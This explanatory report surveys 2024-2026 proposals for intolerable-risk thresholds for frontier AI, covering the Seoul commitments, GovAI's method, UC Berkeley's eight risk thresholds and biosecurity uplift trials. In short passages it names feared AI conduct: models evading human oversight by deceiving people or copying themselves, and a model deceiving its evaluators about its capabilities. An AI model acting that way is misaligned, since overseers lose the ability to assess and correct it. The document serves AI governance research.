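# Proposals for intolerable-risk thresholds for frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

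## What an intolerable-risk threshold is and what was promised in Seoul

An intolerable-risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on the severe risk from frontier AI that a company or government will accept. Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. The severe risks are mostly that someone uses a model to build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or that people lose control of the model itself. The limit needs to be set early because a developer that has already spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to decide that its risks are acceptable.

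The idea entered international politics in May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, the second in a series of intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park, England, six months earlier. Sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds for their own models, and 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on thresholds too. Neither group specified a figure or a test for any limit. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace the work on AI thresholds to the company and government documents from Seoul. They also point to an older model in the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, whose drafters treated some risks as something to prohibit rather than manage.

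### Risk, and three ways to limit it

Risk here means the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), takes this definition from international engineering standards. Likelihood estimates can be based on historical records, models or expert judgement. Severity can be measured in deaths, injuries or money. Either can be expressed as an exact number, a range or a word like "likely", though regulators in other industries mostly want numbers. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

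Those are risk thresholds: limits stated as likelihood and severity of harm. AI developers and regulators mostly use two substitutes. A capability threshold is a limit stated as what a model can do, and a compute threshold is a limit stated as the amount of computation that went into training it. Suppose the worry is that an AI model helps an amateur carry out a biological attack. With figures invented for illustration, the same worry comes out like this:

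| Kind of threshold | How it might read | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Releasing the model must not raise the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people or more by over 1 in 5,000 | Who would attack, with what chance of success, with and without the model |
| Capability threshold | The developer must add safeguards if amateurs with the model complete a set of laboratory tasks at least twice as often as amateurs with a search engine | Performance in a controlled test |
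| Compute threshold | The developer must run biological tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Arithmetic done during training |

The three can give different results for the same model. Suppose ten groups a year seriously attempt such an attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and the model doubles the chance for any group that can use it. If all ten can, the yearly probability of a successful attack rises by about 10 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 1,000, which is five times the risk threshold. If the developer vets its users and only one group gets access, the rise is 1 in 10,000, half the threshold. The model is over the capability threshold in both cases, because its abilities are the same.

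Koessler and colleagues point out that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, because risk also depends on how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. But nobody knows the real values of the "ten" and the "1 in 10,000" in this example. Koessler and colleagues therefore consider risk thresholds the better guide in principle but too unreliable for now to decide anything alone, and they propose using them to help set capability thresholds.

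Compute is an even cruder proxy. A small model trained heavily on virology papers could stay under 10²⁶ operations and still coach an amateur well. But developers can easily count operations and forecast the count before training starts, so Koessler and colleagues want compute thresholds only as a first filter to select models for closer scrutiny. Policymakers have used them in roughly that way. The EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order imposed reporting duties above 10²⁶ operations until it was rescinded in January 2025.

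### The two Seoul texts

The companies signed first, agreeing to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government's press release of that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, names all sixteen. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

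The Seoul commitments have eight numbered paragraphs, of which the second and fourth matter most here. In paragraph II, each company promises to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to monitor whether a model has crossed them or is close to doing so. It will take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", explain how it chose the thresholds, and give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. In paragraph IV, it promises to continue developing and deploying a model only if it assesses that the residual risk, which is the risk left after safeguards, would stay below the thresholds. Paragraph IV also contains the document's strongest sentence, in which the companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the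 risk below the thresholds.

The commitments are voluntary. The preamble lets a company change its approach as the science develops, provided it explains the change publicly. Under paragraph VIII, each company agrees to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its compliance.

The only promise with a deadline was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai) joined just before that summit, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported. By December 2025 the evaluation non-profit METR counted twelve companies with published policies, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). That left eight of the twenty signatories without one, including all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

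The governments' text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), followed on 22 May. In it, ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations". They singled out models that could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Japan and Kenya, but not China, which attended the summit.

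The UK government's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, describes an agreement "to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' statement expresses only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" ahead of the summit in France, so failing to develop them would not break a commitment. The ministers used the word "severe", while "intolerable" appears only in the companies' document. They also attached no consequence to crossing a threshold.

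Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, said in that press release that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work out where risks become severe. The commitment the companies signed is broader than she described, because it covers development as well as release. Governments were still making calls and proposals in September 2026. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that more than 20 national leaders asked UN members that month to explore an institution that would convene states once models cross capability thresholds.

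### The wording that later disputes turn on

Much of the later argument goes back to three pieces of drafting in the companies' document.

The clause "unless adequately mitigated" allows a company to build and sell a model with dangerous abilities as long as the safeguards around it are good enough. Reactions on the day already differed. In the UK government's press release, Beth Barnes of METR spoke of "red lines" past which AI development becomes unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed a commitment to halt models that present extreme risks until the companies can make them safe, and added that other regulation would have to accompany it.

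The wording allows for two kinds of limit. Paragraph II seems to set a point beyond which safeguards are compulsory, because the risk would be intolerable without them. Paragraph IV seems to set a maximum for the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. A risk threshold can serve as this maximum because safeguards lower risk, but a capability threshold cannot do so in the same way, since a filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not remove the underlying knowledge from the model.

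The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the frameworks companies adopted as built largely on "if-then commitments", where reaching a predefined capability triggers a specified response. Amazon's framework is typical. Amazon will not publicly deploy a model that meets a critical capability threshold without appropriate mitigations, so the commitment depends on what counts as "appropriate". In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue that some thresholds should apply regardless of safeguards, because users can bypass a model's restrictions with well-chosen prompts or remove them by further training.

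The Commitments also let companies choose what a threshold measures. A closing note in AGORA's copy allows them to define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place, the context of deployment "and/or other relevant risk factors". This flexibility was probably needed to get sixteen companies to sign one page, and in 2024 there was a decent scientific case for it too, since nobody had shown which measure worked. But it means two companies can both keep the promise with limits that nobody can compare. The labels can also be misleading. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI called its limits "risk thresholds" when it had defined them by capability. They also observe that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a model *could* lead to large-scale harm and left out how *likely* the harm was, although risk depends on both likelihood and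 severity.

The same note ends with the requirement that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached," but it does not name who should assess this. Raman and colleagues offer a sensible test of whether a threshold meets the requirement, which is that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a given model. A threshold based on "severe" harm fails this test if "severe" is left undefined.

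*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the level of risk it has decided to accept. The frameworks usually used subjective language with no measurable condition attached, whether numerical or verbal. The scores call for some caution because SaferAI, the non-profit that produced the study, used its own grading method, and because what companies write may differ from what they do. But the finding about vague language depends little on the grading method, since anyone can check the wording in the frameworks.

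Part of the difficulty is scientific, because a company that set a numerical risk threshold would have no accepted way to prove it had stayed below it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to use state-of-the-art risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues report that there is still no consensus on what that is.

### Uplift, baseline and margin of safety

Capability tests for misuse are usually designed to measure uplift, which is how much using the AI improves a person's performance at a harmful task. A typical study gives one group of volunteers the model and another group something else, has both groups attempt a safe substitute for the dangerous task, and compares the results. If 30% succeed with the model and 20% without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

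The "something else" is the baseline. It might be internet search, textbooks or an earlier AI model, and the choice can determine the result. If the comparison group in the invented study had used last year's model and succeeded 28% of the time, the uplift would have been 2 percentage points, even though the new model's abilities were the same. A related term, marginal risk, means the risk a model adds to the risk that exists without it. Raman and colleagues find this useful for comparisons with standard tools such as internet search. But they warn that if each release is judged only against the models already available, and may be slightly riskier than they are, total risk can rise without any single release looking unacceptable.

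Whoever sets a threshold can leave a margin of safety, which is a deliberate gap between the threshold and the point where they expect severe harm. Testers can miss some of what a model can do, and users may improve it after release. If severe harm becomes likely once a model matches a human expert, a threshold at expert level leaves no margin. Raman and colleagues suggest a threshold halfway to expert level as one option for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) the developer intends to publish, since nobody can recall published weights. However, a wider margin will also catch some models that would have done no harm.

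### The proposals

Five proposals do the most to fill in what the Seoul texts left unspecified. GovAI's starts from tolerable risk and works towards capability limits. The Berkeley centre's covers eight kinds of risk, including discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, which most company frameworks omit. SaferAI's sets a numerical risk tolerance, then looks for indicators that would show whether a developer is within it. Scientists and campaign groups have instead called for red lines, meaning outcomes, behaviours or capabilities that governments should not permit at all. The fifth proposal pairs red lines with earlier warning points called yellow lines. It comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute that trains large models itself, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. China's government did not sign the ministerial statement. The five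 proposals disagree about whether a limit should apply to risk, capability or conduct, whether a developer may cross it if safeguards are in place, and who decides.

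## GovAI's two-step method, from tolerable risk to capability limits

GovAI published its proposal in June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit. In it, Koessler and colleagues recommend that a developer first decide how much risk is tolerable, then use this figure to help choose its capability thresholds. The developer should rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

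GovAI uses two steps because risk is the better guide but capability is easier to test. The risk figure helps determine where to set the capability limit, and most later decisions depend on the capability test.

### Direct and indirect use

Most industries that have risk thresholds use them directly. Before starting an activity, a company estimates its risk and compares the estimate with the threshold. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safety measures and estimates again. Going over the threshold need not end the project, and Koessler and colleagues mention rules under which the company would have to notify its board, get a regulator's permission or run further tests. Many industries have two limits. A company may not go ahead if the risk is above the upper limit, and if the risk is between the two, it must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be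 "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This standard, known as "as low as reasonably practicable", goes back to a British workplace safety law of 1974.

Indirect use of risk thresholds is less common. US nuclear regulators, for example, consult safety goals when deciding whether power plants in general need new requirements. For AI, a developer would choose a capability threshold and accompanying safeguards that keep the estimated risk below the tolerated level.

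To get from a tolerable level of risk to a capability limit, the developer needs a risk model, which maps the paths from a capability to a harm. In one possible path for biological weapons, the AI gives good laboratory advice, more people manage to produce a dangerous virus, some of them release it, and some releases spread. An analyst estimates a probability for each stage, then works backwards from the tolerated harm to find the level of capability at which the total estimated harm would exceed it. Ideally the model would contain every path. Koessler and colleagues concede that this is extremely difficult for a general-purpose technology, and suggest that developers begin with a few key scenarios and draw on data about near misses and small-scale harm.

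Companies already do something like the second step. Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes using threat modelling to choose capability thresholds and designing tests to show when a model is getting close to them. DeepMind's researchers think this is feasible for current and near-future models. They expect to keep revising the thresholds, partly because society's defences will change as AI does.

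### The calculation with invented numbers

The smallest useful risk model has two inputs:

added yearly risk = attempts per year × rise in the chance of success

Suppose, with invented figures, that one group a century makes a serious attempt to start a deadly epidemic, or 0.01 attempts a year, and that a developer will let its model add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a successful attack. The model may then raise each attempt's chance of success by 0.0001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.01, or 1 percentage point. If 5% of attempts would succeed without the model, the capability threshold should be set where the model would raise that to 6%.

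Now suppose the attempts come once a decade. The permitted rise falls to 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point, although the model and the tolerance are unchanged. The right capability threshold therefore depends on how often attempts occur, which tests of the model cannot measure.

The answer also affects whether anyone could enforce the threshold. Suppose testers measure the chance of success with an uplift trial. The standard formula for sample size (for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level) gives these figures:

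| Attempts | Permitted rise | Volunteers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| One a century | 1 point, from 5% to 6% | About 8,000 |
| One a decade | 0.1 points, from 5% to 5.1% | About 750,000 |

No developer will run the second trial, and the first is hardly realistic either. A strict tolerance can produce a capability threshold that is correct in theory but impossible to check. The developer would have to use a cheaper proxy, such as a written test of laboratory knowledge, and leave a safety margin for the gap between the proxy and the actual capability.

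AI may also raise the number of attempts. Someone who would have thought a biological attack hopeless might try it with a capable assistant. The added risk is then new attempts × new chance of success, minus old attempts × old chance. If the model doubles attempts from one to two a century but leaves the chance of success at 5%, the added risk is 0.02 × 0.05 − 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 a year. That is five times the tolerance, but an uplift trial would find no uplift because the chance of success has not changed.

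### The argument over risk and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues defend risk thresholds partly because they make decisions more consistent, even though so much depends on numbers that nobody has. A developer that picks its capability thresholds by feel could easily accept far more expected deaths from cyberattacks than from biological attacks without noticing. Stating both risks in the same unit would expose the mismatch, though they admit that risk estimates alone would do this, without any threshold. A common unit is also hard to apply to some harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in which 272 experts estimated the severity of ten kinds of harm, raises the question of how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression. A threshold in deaths or dollars works well enough for an epidemic or a power cut, but is little help with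 voter suppression.

They also expect risk thresholds to limit motivated reasoning, since a company has to set its risk tolerance before it sees the estimate. Tying the threshold to a decision also makes the estimate less likely to end up in a report that nobody acts on. Risk thresholds appeal to regulators because they leave companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a rule requiring a particular safeguard may soon be out of date.

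A company under pressure can change the estimate instead of the threshold. In the invented example, an analyst who writes down one attempt a century instead of one a decade gives the developer ten times as much room, and nobody can show that the analyst is wrong. Koessler and colleagues propose some remedies for this. Regulators could check the estimates or make their own. Companies could bring in outside assessors, or break a biological attack into stages, from the idea to the release, and have separate people estimate each one. Splitting the estimate this way would make it harder for any one assessor to steer the total, although the company would still choose the assessors and the stages.

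GovAI's researchers consider the unreliability of risk estimates the main argument against their proposal. AI has caused few large incidents to learn from, so analysts must rely on modelling and expert judgement, which both work poorly for rare events. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

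Another objection to risk thresholds is that people will use AI, like electricity, in countless ways that its makers can neither fully foresee nor take responsibility for. Koessler and colleagues think this is a reason to limit which harms count, as courts already do in liability cases, rather than to abandon thresholds. They think the case for holding a developer to a threshold is strongest when a single event could do enormous damage and no other company comes between the developer and the harm. Another complaint is that a threshold forces people to put a value on human life. They reply that companies already do so implicitly whenever they release a model.

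GovAI's researchers conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. A developer would consider the risk estimate alongside expert judgement and established principles of safe design, such as having several independent layers of protection. If the estimate suggested that a capability threshold was too lax, the developer could still keep the threshold because the capability brings substantial benefits or because there are good reasons to distrust the estimate.

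Using the risk threshold only to inform decisions defeats much of its purpose. A company will always have good reasons to distrust an inconvenient estimate, since the paper's main argument is that such estimates are unreliable. But a strict rule would be hard to defend when the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction, because it would block harmless models and let dangerous ones through. The threshold would probably be more useful if crossing it triggered a specific action, such as notifying a regulator or running another round of tests, because the company would then have to act even if it thought the estimate was wrong.

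Testers can apply capability thresholds with much more confidence than risk thresholds. But a developer that ignores likelihood may set a capability threshold in the wrong place, and even a well-placed one can become too lax if the world changes. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to use risk thresholds directly as well, as a second check in case a capability threshold is set wrongly or goes out of date.

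### Choosing the level

Anyone setting a risk threshold has to decide what it covers before deciding how high it should be, because a narrower category needs a stricter limit. US aerospace regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to the earlier total of 90. An AI developer that applied the same generous limit separately to each of ten kinds of biological attack could accept a total risk ten times that limit.

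A risk threshold also has to specify a time period, a geographic area and which causes of harm count. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a period of 12 months would fit the business year but would miss a weapon that takes several years to build. The area may have to be the whole world, because companies sell their models everywhere. They suggest that a threshold could cover only direct harms, which would include attacks by people using the model but exclude job losses it causes. Where a danger exists without AI, they would usually count only the marginal risk, measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. The right baseline for measuring marginal risk is disputed.

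To set the level of tolerable risk, regulators elsewhere have looked at the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving, or weighed costs and benefits, but mostly they have copied each other. This has produced some agreement on risks to individuals, and many regulators limit a person's risk of death to about 1 in a million a year. They have not reached similar agreement about disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country, so a developer that wanted to copy an existing limit could choose among limits that differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

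They think AI may therefore need a proper cost-benefit analysis, which few regulators have attempted. Larger benefits would justify a looser threshold, but somebody has to measure them. Maritime regulators took aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths, with airline revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied it to shipping. This would work badly for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never appears in the revenue of the company whose model helped make it.

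Regulators can account for the cost of safeguards in two ways. They can loosen the threshold itself, so that the public accepts more risk where safety is expensive. Or they can use the two-limit system described above, where cost affects only how much more a company must do when its risk falls between the limits and never excuses it from the upper one. The second approach seems better suited to catastrophic risks, because the expense of safeguards is a poor reason to expose other people to an epidemic.

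The remaining choice is how to treat uncertainty, which depends on whether it is worse to hold back a safe model or to release a dangerous one. If releasing a dangerous one is worse, the threshold should be lower, to create a margin of safety. Koessler and colleagues want a wider margin for severe, irreversible harms. Dutch nuclear regulators build similar caution into their formula, which cuts the allowed probability of an accident a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. They allow a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, but only 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100.

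Koessler and colleagues do not propose a figure for tolerable risk from AI. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose one, but encourage companies to start experimenting in the meantime.

### Whether the estimates have become reliable enough

Their advice was explicitly for 2024. If risk estimates improved, they wrote, risk thresholds should arguably play a more direct part in decisions. Several research groups have since produced work that bears on this, most of it about biological weapons. (SaferAI's quantitative models are part of its own proposal.)

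In the GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built the kind of risk model the 2024 paper called for. It covers epidemics started by an individual or a group of up to five. Righetti estimated how many people have the education and money to try, what share could make a virus and avoid being stopped, what share would attempt it in a given year, how often a release would become an epidemic, and how many people would die. He then supposed that AI had crossed two capability thresholds: a trial had shown that it enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise an influenza virus, and a panel of judges had rated its attack plans satisfactory.

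Without other safeguards, Righetti's central estimate of the yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Eleven reviewers, six of them subject experts and five "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records), gave corresponding median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%, which is decent agreement for such a difficult question. However, his 90% range for the world with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, a factor of almost 90. A limit of 1% would fall in the middle of that range, so a developer could not use the model to determine whether the risk was above or below the limit.

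Righetti also assumed that AI would double the share of graduates who try, as well as improve their chances. He rates the public evidence on how many people would try as weak, though he notes that national security agencies may have private data. The number of people who try, which changed the result tenfold in the invented example, is therefore still among the least certain inputs in a serious model.

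Expert surveys give similar medians and some evidence of how well experts forecast. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

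The experts' own estimates therefore implied that the risk was several times higher than they had thought. But a laboratory trial that summer suggested otherwise. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some novices had only the internet, while the others also had several of the AI models then available, including some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% of those with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, and amounts to five people against four if the groups were about equal in size.

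Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. Their median prediction for the group with AI was 27%, about five times too high. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, while the superforecasters predicted 16%. This was one small trial of models that are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence of how much today's models would help, but better evidence of how well forecasters predict AI's effects. In the earlier survey, they had expected AI to take longer to pass a difficult test than it did, and here they overestimated how much AI would help people with lab work. Because these errors run in opposite directions, a regulator cannot correct them by adjusting every estimate up or down.

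The same forecasters also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, the same as in the earlier survey, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. Those two figures are half the tolerance in the invented example and 100 times it. Parry and colleagues found that when most of the group answered again, after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts, the range narrowed considerably and the median fell to 0.2%. The narrower range is encouraging, but people who have seen each other's answers may converge without becoming more accurate, and outbreaks on this scale are too rare to check the forecasts against.

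Work from 2026 suggests that risk modelling has problems beyond a shortage of surveys. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues concluded that analysts still have trouble checking their models against past events, because sources differ widely on how much damage an attack did and incident databases often don't record whether AI was involved. Most current models also treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. In the invented example, the inputs would not be independent if a more helpful model also attracted more attackers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, which is the first step in building a risk model.

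Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) said that uplift in biology is hard to quantify because the data are uncertain and laboratory work requires hands-on skill. A regulator therefore has little reason to let a risk estimate alone decide a release, and the 2024 advice to let such estimates inform decisions but not determine them still looks right for biological weapons.

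Evidence of what attackers can do without AI may become harder to collect. As people use AI in more of their work, fewer attacks will clearly have happened without it. Jackson and colleagues think researchers may then be able to estimate uplift only through trials with recruited volunteers. Active Site's trial had 153 volunteers, but checking the 1-point threshold in the invented example would take about 16,000.

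## UC Berkeley's thresholds for eight kinds of risk

In a February 2025 paper, Raman and four colleagues at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity recommend thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including a numerical threshold of 25 percentage points of uplift for weapons of mass destruction. GovAI's researchers had explained how to set a threshold but left the level to others. Like them, the Berkeley researchers had no accepted way to estimate the risks. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, because evidence is scarce and the harm could be devastating.

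### How the list grew to eight

The first draft, a working paper from November 2024, covered only malicious use, sorted by what a model can do. Raman and colleagues then held a workshop with people from companies, universities, government and civil society, and read a new draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They came to think that the most likely serious harms would build up gradually, as organisations used AI for more important decisions. For example, an algorithm that unfairly turns down one loan applicant does limited damage, but if many lenders use it, a whole group could lose access to credit.

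The February version therefore added discrimination, socioeconomic disruption and toxic content, which includes hate speech, encouragement to self-harm and sexual images of children. Researchers had already found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in an open dataset used to train AI models, and other people had used models trained on it to make realistic new ones. Raman and colleagues also thought that company frameworks, by focusing on advanced and sometimes futuristic capabilities, neglected the hazards of existing models and let developers avoid responsibility for slow, society-wide effects.

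They define intolerable risks broadly enough to include severe inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes in social values, whether these come from an attack, an accident or a long chain of events. Environmental damage stayed off the list. In shortened form, these are the thresholds:

| Risk | A model crosses the threshold if |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | It is substantially more useful than sources such as the internet and technical manuals for planning and carrying out an attack |
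| Cyberattacks | It can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, changes attackers' methods faster than defences develop, or exposes new kinds of target |
| Autonomy | It can do open-ended research critical to improving AI models, copy itself, substantially speed up research in sensitive fields, or help develop lethal autonomous weapons |
| Persuasion and manipulation | It makes fraud more effective than existing techniques do, or its misinformation causes immediate severe harm that faster spread could worsen |
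| Deception | It can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety |
| Toxicity | It complies with requests for illegal toxic content, or its output has a strong link to large-scale violence or human rights violations |
| Discrimination | Its bias exceeds acceptable industry standards and causes a substantial disparity in outcomes |
| Socioeconomic disruption | It could displace a substantial number of jobs without adequate measures such as a basic income, leaving large groups with no means to live |

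Most of these thresholds are still too vague to apply. Raman and colleagues recommend adding a stated risk tolerance and estimates of likelihood, and they offer templates with letters in place of numbers. In one template, a model crosses the threshold if its research speeds up machine learning by "y%" and makes loss of control "z%" more likely.

Adding numbers would not solve every problem, though. The second toxicity condition applies only after large-scale violence or rights violations have occurred, and the misinformation condition applies only after severe harm. Both conflict with the paper's stated aim of preventing harm in advance. The first toxicity condition is too broad. Taken literally, it covers any model that ever complies with a request for illegal content, and Raman and colleagues say that users can trivially get around virtually all safeguards. Most capable models would therefore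 meet this condition, so it would not help a regulator find the dangerous ones.

### How much margin to leave

Raman and colleagues distinguish three sizes of increase in risk: detectable, substantial and severe. They would set the threshold at "substantial", which they define only as greater than detectable. They don't want it lower because a large enough trial can detect a tiny effect, and a developer who tested carefully would then be worse off than one who hardly tested. They say a small increase should lead to more testing and more spending on safeguards. They don't want the threshold at "severe" because that would leave no margin of safety.

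The UC Berkeley researchers suggest a threshold halfway to expert level to leave extra margin for open models, whose weights are published. But their detailed rule for weapons uses the halfway point for both open and closed models, so open models get no extra margin. A regulator who wanted one would have to choose a stricter threshold for open models, such as a quarter of the way to expert level.

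Raman and colleagues don't list which thresholds should apply regardless of safeguards, but the weapons threshold is presumably among them, since they want testers to have a version of the model that answers without being tricked. If filters don't count, a company that sells access to a closed model has to make the model itself less capable or keep it off the market. They base this rule on how unreliable safeguards were when they wrote, so the case for it would weaken if safeguards became much harder to bypass.

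Another choice is how to treat a trial that gives an uncertain answer. A developer could check whether the average uplift is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the results) is below it. Raman and colleagues offer both options. Suppose the limit is 25 points, and 20% of volunteers succeed without the model and 35% with it:

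| Volunteers in each group | Average uplift | 95% confidence interval | Below the limit on average? | Below it at the upper end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 points | −2 to 32 points | Yes | No |
| 200 | 15 points | 6 to 24 points | Yes | Yes |

The upper-end test seems clearly better than a test of the average. A developer who only has to get the average under the limit has no reason to pay for a bigger trial, and may even prefer a small, unreliable one. Under the upper-end test, the developer has to pay to reduce the uncertainty. Raman and colleagues say a confidence interval that overlaps the threshold should lead to a larger trial, but they don't say whether the developer may release the model in the meantime.

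### The 25-point rule for weapons

The most exact of the eight thresholds concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Raman and colleagues would regard a model as an intolerable risk if it does any of the following at any relevant stage of an attack:

- It raises the chance of success, for someone who attempts the attack, by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raises the accuracy, completeness or other technical quality of an attack plan by at least 25 points on a scale of 0 to 100.
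- Where evaluators rate its effect in some other way, it closes at least half the gap between a non-expert and an expert, provided that this is a rise of at least 10 points.

In its tests of an earlier model, Anthropic had set its "yellow line" at a similar figure, a 25-point rise in accuracy, and its more serious "red line" at a non-expert reaching expert level. Raman and colleagues would therefore call a model intolerable at about the point where Anthropic had put its yellow line. They call their figures provisional and do not calculate how much harm a 25-point rise would cause.

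The rule's main advantage is that a trial could realistically check it. A trial needs at most about 60 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point rise, compared with about 8,000 for a 1-point rise from 5% to 6%. Both figures come from the formula used above for GovAI's method.

Active Site's laboratory trial, in which AI gave novices no measurable advantage, can be used to test models against the limit. If the two groups were about equal in size, the upper end of the confidence interval is an uplift of roughly 7 points, so the models of mid-2025 were well within the limit on that measure. A full check would also have to examine each task separately and cover other stages, such as planning and acquiring materials.

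The rule works less well as a measure of danger. A model that raised an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 20% would stay within the limit, because the increase is only 19 percentage points, even though the chance is multiplied by 20. A model that raised the chance from 40% to 66% would exceed the limit, though it multiplies the chance by only 1.65.

This result is defensible if the number of attempts is the same in both cases, because a rise of 26 points then produces more extra successful attacks than a rise of 19. But people who start at 1% are probably novices, who far outnumber experts. If ten novices make an attempt for every skilled attacker who does, the first model adds 10 × 0.19 = 1.9 successes for every 0.26 that the second one adds. Raman and colleagues say that evaluators must account for the different starting points of novices and experts, but they set the same limit for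 both.

As with GovAI's method, the result also depends on how often people attempt an attack. At one attempt a century, a 25-point rise adds 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400, to the yearly probability of a successful attack. A 24-point rise adds almost as much and stays within the limit. Either increase is about 25 times the tolerance in the invented GovAI example. The median expert in Williams and colleagues' survey put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. If the attack caused such an epidemic, either increase would nearly double that risk.

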